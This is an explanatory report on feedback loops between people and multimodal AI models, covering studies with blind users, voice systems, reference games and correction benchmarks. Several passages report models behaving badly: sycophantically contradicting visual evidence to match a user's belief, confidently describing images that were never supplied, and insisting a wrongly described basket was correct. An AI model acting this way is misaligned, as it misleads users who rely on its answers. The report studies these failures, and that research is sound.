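# Feedback loops between people and multimodal AI models: when collaboration corrects errors and when it adds them

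## The feedback loop between a person and a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in, and sometimes produces, more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. People mostly use these models through conversation. For example, someone sends a photograph and a question, reads or hears the answer, and then asks again or objects. This exchange is a feedback loop because each side's output becomes the other's next input. One cycle of a loop can take less than a minute, or it can take months if it involves people adjusting their habits to a model and developers training its successor on what those people did.

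*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people, describes one short feedback loop. A man with impaired sight was trying to set up his printer without help, and he asked an app how a blind person would change the black ink cartridge. The app's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a detailed explanation that mentioned built-in braille markings. That claim was false, some of the instructions were also inaccurate, and the man challenged them.

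### The steps of the loop

The exchange has five steps. The man sent a photograph and a question (the request), and the model gave an explanation (the answer). He compared the explanation with what he knew of his printer (the check) and objected (the feedback). The model's next response is the revision, which may correct the error or repeat it in new words.

The request depends on common ground, meaning what two partners both know, and know that they both know, about the topic. Be My AI, an app that describes photographs for blind users, starts with almost none. Users can't ask a question with the first picture, so the app describes the whole scene. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of 11 blind users, a woman looking for her keys said "it gave me a bunch of information that I did not want".

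How often the model is wrong depends on what it is asked. In the diary study, 91.8% of the model's first descriptions contained no invented detail, but it gave false information in response to 22.2% of follow-up questions and 34.6% of those about text or graphics.

People rely heavily on prior knowledge when they check a model's output. One participant in *Say It My Way* asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, got "February 2024", and knew that the bag could not be that old. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had little means of verifying. In the diary study, one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, got the answer "no", and learned from a friend who happened to be nearby that it did. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance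 means accepting right outputs and overriding wrong ones, case by case. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation.

The correction rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that become right after feedback. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. For images, *PENDULUM* (2025) defines it as writing text that contradicts the visual evidence to match what the user believes. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for the same tendency in the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, since the answer does not always match the reasoning. Feedback such as "no, look again" does not show whether the user is right, because the wording is the same either way. The model can also do something other than keep or change its answer. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before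 They Read?* (2026) suggests that when picture and text conflict, a system may need to point out the disagreement, ask for clarification or decline to answer.

### What images and sound add

In a typed conversation, the person and the model work from the same words. When the conversation includes a photograph or a voice, they may be working from different information without this being clear from either side's responses.

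The clearest case involves voice systems. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems in staged telephone calls where the caller's words and tone pointed to opposite decisions. In one call, the system played an emergency dispatcher ringing back a crying person who insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems closed the call as routine in all five runs, just as they did with a calm caller. Playing a bank officer, they approved an $8,400 transfer in 19 of 20 runs when the customer authorised it in a frightened voice. Yet three of the four reliably identified the distress or fear when asked directly. Each system had only five runs per condition, and the voices were synthetic, although human listeners heard the intended emotion in every emotional clip. The experiment does establish that a system can register a cue and still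 act as if it had only a transcript.

A model may not even detect a subtler cue. The audio models in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) performed at chance when they had to detect pain in the voice of someone reading neutral sentences, but scored near the maximum when the speaker described the pain.

Models similarly favour text over pictures, though less completely. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) includes an experiment in which six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a blurred image and a sentence that disagreed slightly. Every model correctly gave the image more weight when it was the more reliable source. But the adjustment was only 0.11 to 0.82 of the ideal size, and between 39 and 78% of the answers simply copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence. If models also favour text in conversation, they would tend to give a user's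 objection too much weight relative to a photograph, whether or not the objection is right. This is an inference, since the ruler experiment contained no objections.

A person usually cannot tell which input a model's answer is based on. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying them. The models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, so a user whose skin photograph fails to upload may still receive a diagnosis. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four such models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy with no images at all. Some of that accuracy comes from test wording that gives answers away, so the result does not estimate how often a model ignores an image it does have. The models' reasoning text was not noticeably different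 with and without an image, so a user who reads it to check whether the model used a photograph learns very little.

A right answer is weak evidence that the model used the right part of the picture. In one condition of *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models answered 58.7% of questions correctly, but got both the answer and the visual evidence behind it right only 9% of the time.

Then there is pointing. Two people bent over the same table settle what "that one" means with a finger or a glance, and *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) treats both as crucial information for working out which object a speaker means. Models follow a glance badly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person looking at one of several objects and asked which one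 it was:

| Objects on the table | People | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 46% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 31% | 25% |

The people judged an earlier set of photographs that was about as difficult as the models' set. The models relied on head direction and made little or no use of the eyes. That shortcut will often work in daily life, where people tend to turn their heads along with their eyes. Training on suitable examples helps, but in *Eyes on VLM* (2026) general models with this training still lagged behind specialised gaze models.

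A phone app that receives a single photograph cannot see where the user is looking, and it cannot point to anything. The user and the model therefore have to describe in words what a finger could show immediately. Blind participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) preferred back-and-forth conversation because it let them steer the model to the item they meant and correct its first misreading. When the model had to tell the user where something was, about a third of its answers in the printer user's diary study were partly or wholly wrong.

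### Why the loop counts as a safeguard

Organisations that deploy AI models often rely on this loop to keep errors from doing harm. The formal version is human oversight, which some laws require. A person monitors the AI system and has the power to correct or stop it. In the informal version, organisations advise users to check important answers themselves. Both depend on a person noticing the error and the model accepting the correction.

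Either half of the loop can fail. Participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used the app to identify medicines and confirm doses, and its errors included wrong doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Someone who asks because they cannot read the label can't easily catch such an error without a pharmacist, a sighted friend or some other source. In the staged calls, the person at the other end was the one who needed protection, and had no reason to correct anything. A model that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones, so corrections can add errors.

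### When the loop raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A small model, this report's own illustration with invented numbers, sets the repairs against the damage. Suppose that the AI model's first answer is right with probability *a*. The person notices a wrong answer with probability *d*, and the objection repairs it with probability *r*. The person challenges a right answer with probability *f*, and the challenge spoils it with probability *b*. Then

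final accuracy = *a*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

The first term covers right answers that stay right, and the second covers wrong answers that the loop corrects. The correction rate defined above corresponds to *r*, calculated over the wrong answers that drew an objection.

Let the person notice half of the errors and objections repair half of those (*d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5). Let the person challenge one right answer in ten, and let three in ten of those challenges spoil it (*f* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3). Per thousand questions:

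| | *a* = 0.80 | *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at first | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 50 | 12.5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 24 | 28.5 |
| Right answers at the end | 826 | 934 |

The same person, responding in the same way, raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.826 in the first case and lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.934 in the second. With the better model, the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Gains and losses cancel when the model's accuracy is *a* = *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*) = 0.25/0.28, or about 0.89.

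That threshold depends considerably on how the person and the model behave. If the answers are hard to check and the person notices only one error in five, the threshold falls to about 0.77, and the loop does slight harm even at *a* = 0.80. If the model yields to only one mistaken challenge in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.96.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* for text models that review their own answers, using the share of right answers kept (here 1 − *fb*) and the share of wrong answers repaired (here *dr*). On a set of school mathematics problems, review raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1% but lowered that of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo from 93.6 to 92.1%. Qwen-Max started higher still, at 96.1%, yet gained slightly because it kept 99.9% of its right answers. These are old models and no human took part, so the results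 show only that review can either raise or lower accuracy.

The same experiments suggest that the quantities in the formula are hard to adjust one at a time. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to look for errors, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29.3% to 48.7% on average, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that stressed confidence had the opposite effect. A human checker probably faces a similar trade-off, since someone who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also challenge more right answers.

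The formula compares the pair with the model alone, but other comparisons are also useful. Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. Augmentation, a weaker result, means that a person with a model does better than the person alone. In the second column of the table, the pair scores 0.934 and the model alone would score 0.95. If the person would score 0.70 unaided, the pair achieves augmentation but not complementarity.

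This picture allows only one round, but real exchanges may have many. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the relation to repeated self-review by assuming that the two shares stay constant. With the illustrative numbers above, accuracy then moves towards 0.89 from either side, so repeated review improves the weaker model's accuracy and keeps lowering the stronger one's. The assumption is doubtful when a person is in the loop. In the diaries behind *Say It My Way*, users whose exchanges failed often stopped early, at a median of three rounds, while a few others continued for ten or more.

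The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. A loop that makes three trivial answers wrong and corrects one wrong dose lowers accuracy but may still be worth having. The formula does not account for answers that are partly right or for a model that declines to answer. It also assumes that the person accepts the model's last answer, although someone who notices an error can disregard the model. Finally, the person is unlikely to have the same chance of noticing every error. For example, if a label is too blurred for the model to read, the person may not be able to read it either.

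### Loops within a conversation and loops over months

The formula holds the person and the model fixed, which is reasonable for a single conversation, but both change over months. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers as accurate ones accumulated, so *d* fell even though the model had not changed.

The model can change too, through training. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which users' choices become training data for an AI system, the trained system influences what users choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training. Its main case is the recommender system, software that suggests videos, products or routes, but it extends the idea to chatbots. In one simulation it discusses, police officers went to the districts with the highest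 predicted crime. They found more crime where there were more of them, and the records of that crime led to more patrols in the same places, until the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical data.

Within a conversation, feedback is usually deliberate, and the person who gives it sees the revised answer and can object again. In the slow loop, people often give feedback without meaning to, by clicking or accepting, and its effects reach other people much later. The slow loop is also far harder to study. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the available data typically record users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their systems.

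## Establishing what is being talked about

If a user asks about "the small one on the left" and the model accurately describes a different object, the answer may be true but useless. Psychologists studied how people avoid such misunderstandings long before AI models joined conversations, and researchers now run the same kind of experiment with a model in place of one or both people.

### How two people settle on a description

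Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued in *Referring as a collaborative process* that speaker and listener work together to establish which object is meant, whereas a writer does this alone for a distant reader. In their account, the speaker presents a description and the listener has to accept it before the conversation moves on. A listener who did not hear it may ask "What?", and one who finds that it fits several things may ask "Which one?". The two then repair, expand or replace the description until both accept it. Speakers often count on this help. For example, one person describing an abstract figure said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone that invited a better suggestion.

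*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. It succeeds when both partners believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. That standard is higher for a book's identification number, which listeners repeat back, than for gossip. People also look for positive signs of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply or visible attention, because a listener who doesn't object may still have misunderstood. In a typed conversation with a model, the main sign available is a fitting reply, and a fluent model can produce one even after picking the wrong object.

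Clark and Brennan add that partners try to minimise their combined effort. A rough description followed by one question may take less effort overall than a perfect description, so a speaker who starts vaguely is not necessarily being careless.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account with a matching game. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen with the same 12 tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. Each pair did this six times with the same figures, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) recount. In games of this kind, people's descriptions typically become shorter and more stable while accuracy rises. Brennan and Clark (1996) called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners to see an object in a particular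 way.

### What shared words leave out

A pact is known only to the partners who made it, unlike the ordinary meaning of a word, which a whole language community knows. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Stony Brook University in which pairs described baskets to each other over several rounds. One person identified a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". The phrase doesn't describe how the basket looks, and only the partner who had been there could use it.

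People who only overhear a conversation don't understand it as well as those taking part. Zeng and colleagues cite a study by Schober and Clark (1989) in which overhearers did worse at the matching task than the matchers, who could ask questions and confirm what they understood. When Wang and colleagues (2025) had multimodal models act as overhearers, the models did worse than human overhearers and, unlike them, did not improve over repeated rounds.

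Repeating a partner's words does not prove common ground either. Zeng and colleagues measure overlap as the share of content words in a new description that also appeared in the previous description of the same object. If a pair begins with ten content words and later uses only two of them, the overlap is 100%. A model that repeats all ten also scores 100%, although it has saved its partner no effort. The researchers therefore interpret overlap together with description length.

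Some of the common ground may not be in words. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, filmed groups of four building a Lego structure. Three members each saw a different side view of the target, and only the fourth could touch the blocks. Excluding one group that took far longer than the rest, sessions averaged 190 utterances, 33 block moves and 23 gestures. Language models given records of the speech, gestures and moves had difficulty tracking both the progress of the building and the group's shared beliefs. In Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues' *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), pairs playing the puzzle game Portal 2 also used gaze and actions to work out what an ambiguous instruction meant.

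### The basket experiment

Zeng and colleagues chose 12 baskets because they have no obvious individual names. The director saw them in a target order and described them one at a time in a typed chat. The matcher saw the same baskets mixed with several others and had to put the 12 in the target order. Both could write as much as they liked. Each pair kept their roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and saw their score after each round.

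The study compared 89 pairs in four combinations of people and GPT-5.2. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI model, but not which. The model had the full conversation history, and the researchers set its reasoning effort to "none" so that it would reply quickly.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
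| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| Human and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

Human pairs finished with accuracy above 90% and used fewer words with each round. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped create. AI pairs started with better accuracy than human pairs but needed about three times as many words, and their word count did not fall. By round 4 their accuracy was 77%.

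The decline was steepest when the model described and a person matched. The fitted line drops 15.3 points a round, or about 46 points between the first round and the last. In one such pair, the matcher had trouble telling two similar baskets apart and asked questions such as whether the band had a zigzag pattern. The questions helped the matcher place the right basket in the first two rounds. In round 3 the model described a cat-shaped basket instead. In round 4 it described one that the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher said so, the model replied that the basket was correct for the current position. Some matchers who started out asking questions appeared to give up.

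Pairs in which a person described items to the model used more words and turns in every round than any other combination of partners. One person describing a rabbit basket adopted the model's phrase "little feet", but the model kept bringing back "red eyes" from an earlier round. On a five-point scale, people rated an AI partner's capability at 2.6 to 2.8 and a human partner's at 4.7 to 4.8.

Part of the fall in accuracy may have little to do with naming. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood the description perfectly would put the basket in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues list both these ordering errors and the failure to settle on descriptions as causes of the decline, but do not estimate how much either contributed. The ordering errors could also lower the measured overlap, since descriptions of different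 baskets use different words.

The instructions may also have encouraged some of the wordiness. They required the AI matcher to draft a question before every message, even if only to confirm a feature, and many of its messages ended with an unnecessary confirmation question. In a follow-up with simpler instructions, an AI pair used between 905 and 1,173 words a round instead of about 1,400. That was still at least twice as many as human pairs needed in their first round, and accuracy fell from 100% to 75%.

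### Whether reasoning would have helped

An obvious objection is that the researchers tested the model with its reasoning switched off. This is only partly true, because the instructions made GPT-5.2 write out which baskets its partner might confuse before it sent a message. Zeng and colleagues also ran AI pairs at higher reasoning settings:

| Reasoning effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Words, round 1 to round 4 |
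|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% | 1,355 to 1,384 |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 1,232 to 1,134 |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 1,287 to 1,467 |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% | 1,981 to 1,809 |

The researchers saw no evidence of common ground in these runs because accuracy did not rise steadily. That reading is too strict, since a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve, and all three settings finished well above the 77% of the main experiment. But each setting had at most two runs, and a single basket changes a run's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, so it is still unclear whether reasoning prevents the decline. The runs do suggest that reasoning doesn't make the descriptions much shorter.

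All of these runs paired the model with a copy of itself. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy started at 25 or 33%, depending on which model was the director, and never rose above 63%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started at 92 or 83% and fell to 50%. These conditions also had at most two runs each, but the results raise the possibility that copies of one model do well together because they describe and interpret pictures in the same way.

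The follow-ups included no people, so they cannot show whether reasoning would help a mixed pair. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. Pairs played five blocks of ten turns with ten tangrams, swapping roles each turn. The matcher chose a figure but could not reply, and both players then saw whether the choice was right. Over the five blocks, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% in human pairs and from 56% to 99% in AI pairs, but only from 54% to about 70% in mixed pairs.

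Mixed pairs did not reach the human level even with some reasoning switched on. It is less clear why AI pairs improved so much in Jones and colleagues' study but got worse with the baskets. Jones and colleagues' players learned the result after every description, whereas the basket players waited until the end of a round. Jones and colleagues' players also had no long chats to keep track of, and the model in that study had some reasoning switched on. Any of these differences could be responsible.

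### Why mixed pairs do badly

The partners in the tangram game differ most visibly in style. People in human pairs mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six. GPT-5 mostly described geometry, and AI pairs still used 56 words per description at the end. Jones and colleagues tested whether this difference in style explains the gap by instructing the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on.

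With the new instructions, descriptions in mixed pairs became about as short as those in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly better than with the original instructions but remained well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions reached very high accuracy with short descriptions, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

Another possible explanation for the gap was that GPT-5 did not learn from its successes. With the original instructions, it did not reuse more of a description after that description had worked for a human matcher, although directors in every other combination did. With the new instructions, GPT-5 also reused more of the successful descriptions, but the gap persisted. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form shared names belongs to a pair rather than an individual, because partners must start with compatible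 ways of seeing the figures. The experiments are consistent with that explanation but do not measure how either partner sees a figure.

People may not notice the problem. With the new instructions, 59% of participants believed their AI partner was human, a rate no different from guessing.

Easier pictures can also hide the difference between partners. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of AI models played a game in which each player saw three everyday photographs and the two had to work out which ones they shared. Over three rounds, pairs of GPT-4.1, an older model, scored an average of 15.0 out of 18, close to human pairs' 16.6. But they used 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns.

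The score also overstated how well GPT-4.1 did, because the model tended to copy its partner's guesses, which raised its score whenever the same answers happened to be correct for both players. Imai and colleagues used a computer to score how closely each description matched its photograph. People had the best results even though their descriptions matched less closely as the rounds went on, since a name that both partners already know no longer needs to describe the photograph well.

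### When a model should ask

People interrupt to fix a misunderstanding about every 84 seconds on average, according to research cited in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026). Models rarely do so unprompted. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) analysed conversation logs and found that language models made far fewer attempts than people to establish shared understanding, as summarised by Zeng and colleagues.

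More questions are not always better, as the AI matcher's constant confirmations show. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it can change. Suppose that the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, and that after an answer from the user it would be right with probability *q*. Let a wrong guess cost *L* and a question cost *c*. Asking is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*

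With the invented values *p* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.95, asking a question is worthwhile if an error is more than about seven times as bad as asking. An error in checking a medicine dose surely is, but an error in sorting holiday photographs may not be. This calculation is a numerical form of Clark and Brennan's standard of "sufficient for current purposes". A model that cannot use the reply (*q* = *p*) gains nothing by asking, however unsure it is.

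Ali and colleagues examined whether models ask for clarification at the right moments. Each item paired three grids of nine coloured squares with a description that a person had written for a human partner in a game, such as "Bottom left is bright pink". People in the original game picked the right grid 92% of the time. The researchers first had each model choose a grid five times and took the majority answer. They then repeated the items, telling the models to ask for clarification when uncertain.

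| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it had to answer | 91% | 71% |
| Items on which it asked a question | 13% | 24% |
| Earlier accuracy on those items | 71% | 63% |
| Share of its earlier errors among those items | About 42% | About 31% |

The last row is calculated from the three above it. A model that asked at random would ask about the same share of its errors as of all items, which is 13% for GPT-5-mini and 24% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-5-mini did much better than chance, but it would have answered most of the items it asked about correctly anyway, and it asked about fewer than half of its errors. It also asked more often when the colours were similar. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was only slightly better than chance, and no better on the smaller set of items that GPT-5-mini also saw. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

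It is harder to tell whether a model's questions reflect its own uncertainty. Ali and colleagues estimated confidence from how often the five answers agreed. Agreement averaged 96% on the items where GPT-5-mini asked a question, compared with 99% overall. A model can give the same wrong answer five times, so agreement may be a poor measure of uncertainty. The result does show that high agreement doesn't guarantee that a question is unnecessary.

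The content of the questions was also a problem. One of the researchers judged 42% of the larger Qwen model's 116 questions in the smaller set relevant to the task. Some others were very general, such as which grid the speaker meant. She answered the relevant questions and responded to the rest with a clearer description. With this help the model got 86 of the 116 items right, down from 90, while the average agreement among its answers rose from 87% to 90%. A loss of four items is too small to establish harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Nobody ran the same test on GPT-5-mini's questions, which might have been more useful.

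### Requests that arrive in pieces

When a user answers a clarifying question, the model has to combine information from several messages. It has to do the same when users start with a rough request and add conditions as they think of them, which they often do. Imai and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence that models perform worse over several turns than in a single one. In the conversation logs that Shaikh and colleagues analysed, early failures to establish shared understanding predicted poor performance later. A plausible reason is that when a model guesses at a missing detail without saying so, it bases its later answers on the guess.

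Longer exchanges can also hurt performance when no information is missing. In Imai and colleagues' photograph game, the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from round to round, while people's scores rose. Those two models wrote nearly twice as much as GPT-4o-mini, which improved. Imai and colleagues suggest that the growing length of the text may be the cause, but they did not vary length separately.

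Pictures make the effect of each added instruction visible. In Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues' *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), one model sees a target picture and tells an image generator how to draw it. After each attempt, the describing model compares the result with the target and sends another instruction, for up to ten turns. Each drawing shows how the generator has interpreted the conversation so far, which a chat reply such as "got it" does not.

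The describing model had the most influence on picture quality, but the generator determined whether further instructions improved the picture or made it worse. Weaker describers commented mainly on surface properties and tended to stop after a few turns. Graphs of functions and geometric diagrams were the hardest to reproduce. The automated ratings behind some of these comparisons are rough, since even the best automated judge showed only slight to fair agreement with human preferences. No person took part in the conversations. A person who noticed that the generator had misunderstood could at least describe the target differently.

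### Training models to ask and to name

Some researchers have tried to give models a rule for when to ask clarifying questions. Ali and colleagues describe work by Testoni and Fernández (2024) and by Zhang and Choi (2025) that uses the spread of a model's possible answers to decide whether a question is needed. Khalid and colleagues (2020) instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to teach a system to choose a clarification strategy in reference games. The first approach depends on the spread indicating when a question is needed, and the high agreement among GPT-5-mini's answers suggests that it sometimes does not.

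More of the training research that these papers review is about naming. Every extra word takes a person effort, but ordinary training gives a model little reason to be brief. Jones and colleagues summarise work in which Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for being understood and penalised it for long messages. After this training, the model and its human listeners developed shared short names, which had not happened without it. The model always spoke and the person always listened, so the experiment did not test whether the model could adopt a name that a person proposed.

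*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) trained models on examples of people shortening their descriptions, then tested them on text alone to keep difficulties with vision from affecting the results. The models shortened their messages by up to 26% in a naming game and answered questions about documents better than models without this training. They still did not form shared names as well as people do.

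## Whether models make use of correct feedback

When the user and the model are referring to the same thing, the user can notice an error and object. In the accuracy formula given earlier, *r* is the probability that such an objection leads the model to correct a wrong answer. People often ask for revisions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found such requests in about 10% of 159,134 queries from real ChatGPT conversations.

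In most experiments on the subject, the model is challenged on every wrong answer and never on a right one. Because *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, *r* is easy to measure, but feedback can hardly do any harm. A high correction rate under these conditions doesn't show that the same model would gain from feedback from an ordinary user, who sometimes challenges right answers too.

### An early test with pictures

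Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *InterFeedback*, tested ten small open models on questions with images, using 3,940 mathematics problems from MathVerse and 1,730 expert-level questions from MMMU-Pro. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the design shows how hard it is to interpret a correction rate.

A larger model, such as GPT-4o, played the user. Since it also makes mistakes, the researchers kept only the questions that it answered correctly and the tested model got wrong. Each tested model therefore had its own set of questions. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, got 3,052 MathVerse problems wrong, and 295 of them were used in its test with GPT-4o. The tested model then received one round of feedback, either simple (only that its answer was wrong) or detailed (with an explanation as well).

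On MathVerse, with GPT-4o giving the feedback, LLaVA-OneVision-7B corrected 18.0% of its errors after simple feedback and 36.2% after detailed feedback, which included an explanation. Eight of the other nine models also corrected more of their errors with detailed feedback. Qwen2-VL-7B was the exception, correcting 72.2% with simple feedback and 66.8% with detailed feedback.

The 72.2% is puzzling because Qwen2-VL-7B had solved only 22.5% of MathVerse, and being told that an answer is "incorrect" doesn't teach geometry. Either the model could already solve most of these problems and had made careless mistakes, or it had few other answers left to try.

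Correction rates presumably also depend on the choice of questions. When Gemini 1.5 Flash simulated the user, the test set grew to 470 problems and simple feedback corrected only 44.9% of them, although the feedback carried the same information in both cases. Correction rates are therefore not comparable between feedback givers, but simple and detailed feedback from the same giver can still be compared. For four of the ten models on MathVerse, Gemini's explanations corrected fewer errors than the word "incorrect" alone, even though Gemini had solved every problem it was explaining. MiniCPM-V corrected 25.4% of its errors without the explanation and 16.6% with it.

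The published results list more test questions (2,953) than errors (2,933) for one model, which is impossible under the selection rule. Small differences in these figures therefore deserve little weight.

### What a guesser would score

Zhao and colleagues also had a person give the feedback. One trained user, who understood all the questions, worked through 120 tasks with four leading models of the time. Eighty of the tasks were visual logic puzzles, such as finding the next shape in a sequence. The user gave a short hint after the first wrong answer, a longer explanation after the second, and the solution after the third.

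OpenAI's o1 solved 46.7% of the tasks before any feedback and got 64 wrong. It corrected 25 of those errors (39.1%) after the first round of feedback and 12 of the remaining 39 (31%) after the second. The second-round rate is 18.8% when calculated from all 64 initial errors, but that total includes the 25 already corrected.

Most of the questions had four options. A model that rules out its wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right one time in three. If that guess is also wrong, a guess between the remaining two will be right half the time. The table compares this guessing strategy with the four models, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

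| | Errors before feedback | Fixed in round 1 | Fixed in round 2, of those still open | Fixed over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 42% | 44% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 37% | 49% | 68% |
| OpenAI o1 | 64 | 39% | 31% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 81 | 37% | 31% | 57% |
| Guessing by elimination | – | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that human feedback can improve leading models. Accuracy rose, but two of the models did about as well as the guesser and two did worse, so the figures don't show that any of them used the content of the hints. The paper's headline claim that o1 scores below 50% appears to refer to the 46.7% from before the feedback, whereas o1 corrected 58% of its errors over two rounds.

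The comparison does not prove that the models ignored the hints either. Some tasks may have had no options to eliminate, and the errors left in round two are the harder ones. But Zhao and colleagues did see elimination in two runs on the same puzzle, where o1 started with different wrong answers and then went through the remaining options until it reached the right one. They mention this as an observation about reasoning and don't compare their correction rates with it.

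### Feedback compared with fresh attempts

A fair test has to ask what the model would have achieved by simply trying again. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, do this for 16 recent models on seven text benchmarks. They use two measures:

- Pass@*K* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *K* independent attempts, each of which starts from the original question.
- Seq@*K* is the share that it solves within *K* attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and receives feedback after each failure.

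If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each fresh attempt, its chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.2 and five attempts, this is 67%. A rise from 20% to 67% over five attempts with feedback would therefore be no better than retrying without feedback.

For Claude Opus 4.7, feedback did far more than fresh attempts:

| Benchmark | First attempt | Within five fresh attempts | Within five attempts with feedback |
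|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (complicated instructions) | 47% | 63% | 100% |
| CLBench RSA (applying a system of rules) | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 2% | 3% | 63% |
| CLBench DKR (specialist reasoning) | 0% | 7% | 50% |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 3% | 3% | 27% |

The last column somewhat overstates the model's performance because, where Yen and colleagues tried several kinds of feedback, it reports only the kind that worked best on the same tasks. Most rows are based on 30 tasks, and the second on only ten. Still, the comparison with fresh attempts shows that recent models do use the content of feedback, at least for text, which answers an objection that InterFeedback leaves open. A single value of *r* can mean little, since the same model repaired every error on one benchmark and about a quarter on another.

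Models also differ in how much they gain. On AdvancedIF, the gap between the best and the worst of seven models shrank from 33.3 points under Pass@5 to 6.7 points under Seq@5. Part of that is a ceiling effect, because all seven scored between 93 and 100% with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark, the gap between four models grew from 10.8 to 51.7 points:

| HumanEval Pro, 40 tasks | Five fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown the failed tests |
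|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 33% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 33% | 33% | 46% |

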